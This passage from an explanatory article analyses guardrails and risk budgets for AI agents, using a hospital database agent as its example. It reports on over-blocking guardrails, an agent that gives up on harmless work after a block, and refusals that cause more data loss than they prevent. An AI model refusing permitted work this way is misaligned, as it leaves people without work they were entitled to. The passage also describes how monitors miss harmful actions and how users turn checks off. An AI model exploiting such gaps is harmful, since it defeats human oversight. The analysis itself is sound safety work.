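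| Switch to a safe fallback after a rejection | Adds the fallback's own risk | 46 or fewer, but some of the other work gets done |
| Raise the budget to 4.2 per cent | More risk to spend | 365 of 36,500 |

**Fewer actions and narrower permissions** hardly change the number of risky actions that can pass, but they reduce the number that the company has to reject. Narrower permissions don't have to make an agent much less useful. *SkillGuard* (2026) blocks everything that an agent's add-on hasn't listed in advance as needed. Success on harmless tasks stayed the same with two coding agents and fell slightly with a third. An incomplete list can still block legitimate work.

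**Reversible actions** make the largest difference in the table. If the agent moves a database into storage for 30 days instead of deleting it, a mistake destroys the records only if the restore also fails. The company can test the restore process directly, since about 3,000 successful restores in a row would support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic similarly lets its coding agent edit files inside a project without a safety check, because developers can review those edits through version control. But a leak of patient data can't be undone, so this response doesn't help a company worried about leaks.

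A second guardrail helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, and all of the remaining risk comes from actions that the first one missed. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between AI judges, adding the second guardrail would raise the number of accepted actions from 46 to about 102. At a correlation of 0.77, the number would rise only to 58.

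The second check also has to examine actions that the first guardrail accepted, or it can't reduce missed harms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses a low-compute classifier to screen conversations and sends only the suspicious ones to a higher-compute classifier. This saves computing, but the second classifier can't catch anything that the first one didn't flag. The second stage of Anthropic's coding guardrail has the same limit.

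**Human reviewers** make mistakes, and they can check only a limited number of actions. The hospital company has about 100 risky actions a day, so at ten minutes each, a few people could review them all. If 7.2 per cent of all actions needed approval, people would have to review 7.2 million a day. At one minute each, that would take 15,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes reviewing every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

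The 13.6 per cent in the table is the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's test. That share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Specialists who see a few unusual cases a day would presumably do better, but for the risk budget to cover all 36,500 risky actions, they would have to catch 99.87 per cent of the harmful ones. They could get near that only if the evidence they saw showed which actions were harmful. For example, if the 10^-4 is the chance of a disk failing during a migration, no reviewer can tell in advance which migration will go wrong.

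**A fallback**, like the backup policy in ARIA's original plan, gets some of the work done after the guardrail rejects an action. The hospital agent might copy a failing database instead of migrating it, then wait. The company still has to count the fallback's risk. At a risk of 10^-6 each, 36,454 fallbacks would add 0.036 to the total, more than three times the budget.

**A larger budget** should be an open decision by whoever set the original one. Accepting one risky action a day would raise the yearly risk from 1 to 4.2 per cent, which a hospital might accept in return for a more useful agent. Accepting all of them would mean 3.65 expected losses a year and a 97 per cent chance of at least one. A company could reach the same risk without telling anyone by setting the threshold at 10^-4 and never multiplying it by the number of actions.

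### What strict guardrails cost

A strict guardrail can block most of a robot's safe work. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones that attackers had disguised. Without a guardrail, the robot completed 65 per cent of the safe instructions and caused harm in 48 per cent of the attacks. RoboSafe, the strictest of the six guardrails tested, cut harm to 6 per cent of attacks. But it also blocked 91 per cent of the safe instructions, so the robot completed only 11 per cent of them, and tasks took more than four times as long. AgentSpec blocked the fewest safe instructions, 3 per cent, and barely affected completion, but harm fell only to 36 per cent of attacks.

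Other tests of strict guardrails found smaller but still substantial drawbacks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but raise an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared a coding agent's work with and without 15 guardrails that the system had learned from past failures. They found 129 improvements in safety and 32 adverse effects. In 55 runs, including some of those with improved safety, the agent failed to finish harmless work, often because it gave up after a block instead of continuing with the safe parts.

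A guardrail that barely reduces task completion may also prevent little harm. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on office tasks where an action breaks a rule only because of what happened earlier, such as a missing approval. Agents with guardrails still completed 94 to 99 per cent of their tasks, but the best guardrail let through 39 per cent of these violations, and several let through all of them. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on ordinary computer tasks with hidden hazards. The best guardrail judged 80 per cent of single actions correctly, but it reduced the share of tasks with unsafe results only from 38 to 33 per cent. It made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but also stopped one run that would have succeeded.

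Guardrails in everyday use block far less. Anthropic's coding guardrail wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of real tool calls in the version described earlier. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewing model rejected 7 of 10,000 actions, some of which may have been harmful. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic. An earlier version refused 0.38 per cent and needed 23 per cent more computing, which was enough to limit its use. The companies running these systems have to keep customers, and the coding guardrails still miss roughly a tenth of dangerous actions in tests, so their low block rates are weak evidence of how much a guardrail would block under a limit of 10^-7.

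Small error rates add up over a long task. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of an agent's harmless calls flagged at least one call in 59 per cent of its runs. The figure would have been about 69 per cent if the flags had been independent, but they tended to fall in the same runs. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4 per cent, each hospital agent would be wrongly blocked about four times a day.

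How much a block disrupts an agent's work depends on what happens next. Anthropic's agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way. In the Codex snapshot, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven rejections and asked the user after the other three. A guardrail can even improve an agent's work if it helps the agent correct its mistakes. On 20 ordinary phone tasks, the same agent succeeded at eight with *CORA* and six without it, a difference small enough to be luck.

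Every check also takes time and money, whether or not it blocks anything. The state-based check that Cong and colleagues used to audit a company's marketing agent took a median of 0.43 seconds and $0.0028 per action. Checking all 36.5 billion hospital actions this way would cost about $102 million a year, compared with $102 for checking only the 36,500 risky ones.

### How many harmless actions per harmful one?

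The rarer harmful actions are, the larger the share of blocked actions that are harmless. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out the same problem in medical screening, where even a good test for a rare disease gives many false alarms.

Suppose the hospital company used a guardrail like Anthropic's earlier one, which wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and catches 83 per cent of dangerous ones. The agents take 100 million actions a day. If one in a million is harmful, then on an average day:

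1. There are 100 harmful actions, and the guardrail blocks 83 of them.
2. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the other 100 million, or about 400,000.
3. So it blocks about 4,800 harmless actions for every harmful one.

If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the ratio would be about five to one with exactly the same guardrail.

Tests of agent monitors show the same effect. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1 per cent of runs were bad, and 60 per cent of the alerts from a monitor with a 5.6 per cent false alarm rate were real. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector with a 10 per cent false alarm rate. A quarter of its alerts would be correct if 5 per cent of runs failed, but only 6 per cent would be if 1 per cent failed. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector gave 12 false alerts for every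 real one when 2 per cent of runs were attacks, and would give about 250 if 0.1 per cent were.

*Structural Baselines* recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts that a team can handle. This is practical for a monitor that passes alerts to people, but a guardrail with a risk budget could then allow too much harm because the team is small. The company should instead work out how many alerts its risk budget implies. If the team can't handle them all, the company should reject the excess or hire more people.

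Even with a perfectly calibrated estimator, the guardrail would block many harmless actions for each harmful one. If 10,000 actions each have a harm probability of 10^-4, on average only one would cause harm, so rejecting them all blocks 9,999 harmless actions to prevent one harm. Among actions just above a limit of 1.3 × 10^-7, the guardrail blocks nearly 8 million harmless ones for each harmful one. The estimator can reduce this ratio only by using information that distinguishes the actions, such as whether each database has a working backup.

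### When refusing causes harm

Most of the 36,454 rejected actions would have helped a hospital. If each was worth $50, rejecting actions with a harm probability of 10^-4 costs $50 ÷ 10^-4 = $500,000 per loss prevented. That seems cheap for protecting a hospital's patient records. At a harm probability of 1.3 × 10^-7, the cost rises to about $390 million. At the equal limit of 1.4 × 10^-13, rejecting an action worth even one cent amounts to paying $73 billion per loss prevented. A company can use this calculation to check whether its risk budget matches what it would pay to prevent the harm.

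Refusing can also cause the harm that the budget is meant to prevent. Suppose one in 100 of the rejected actions is a migration to rescue a failing database. The migration has a 10^-4 chance of destroying the records, but leaving the database alone has a 10^-3 chance. Rejecting about 365 such rescues a year leads to 0.36 expected losses, while carrying them out would lead to 0.036. None of those 0.36 losses count against the budget, because no accepted action caused them. The company could therefore record very few losses while hospitals lost more data than before. For rescues, the guardrail should compare the action with the realistic alternative, as with the ageing disk earlier, and the company should track losses that follow a refusal.

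People also work around guardrails that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's users responded to frequent approval requests by switching to a mode with no enforced limits, or by permanently allowing every command that starts with "python". According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks turned off. In the hospital example, if 127 of the 100,000 instances ran their risky actions without a guardrail, at 10^-4 each, those actions would use up the budget's entire allowance for risky actions. ARIA makes the same point about whole systems in its plan, which says that a system's safety matters only if the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives.

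These are good reasons to look at what people do instead before making a guardrail stricter, but weaker reasons to loosen the budget. Most refusals lead to a retry or a delay, which a hospital can recover from, but it can't recover destroyed records. The people who benefit from a permissive agent may also not be the people it harms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends leaning towards whichever error is less harmful to the product, which works when the company bears the consequences of both errors. When patients bear the consequences of one, the company shouldn't decide alone how many useful actions would justify losing an archive.
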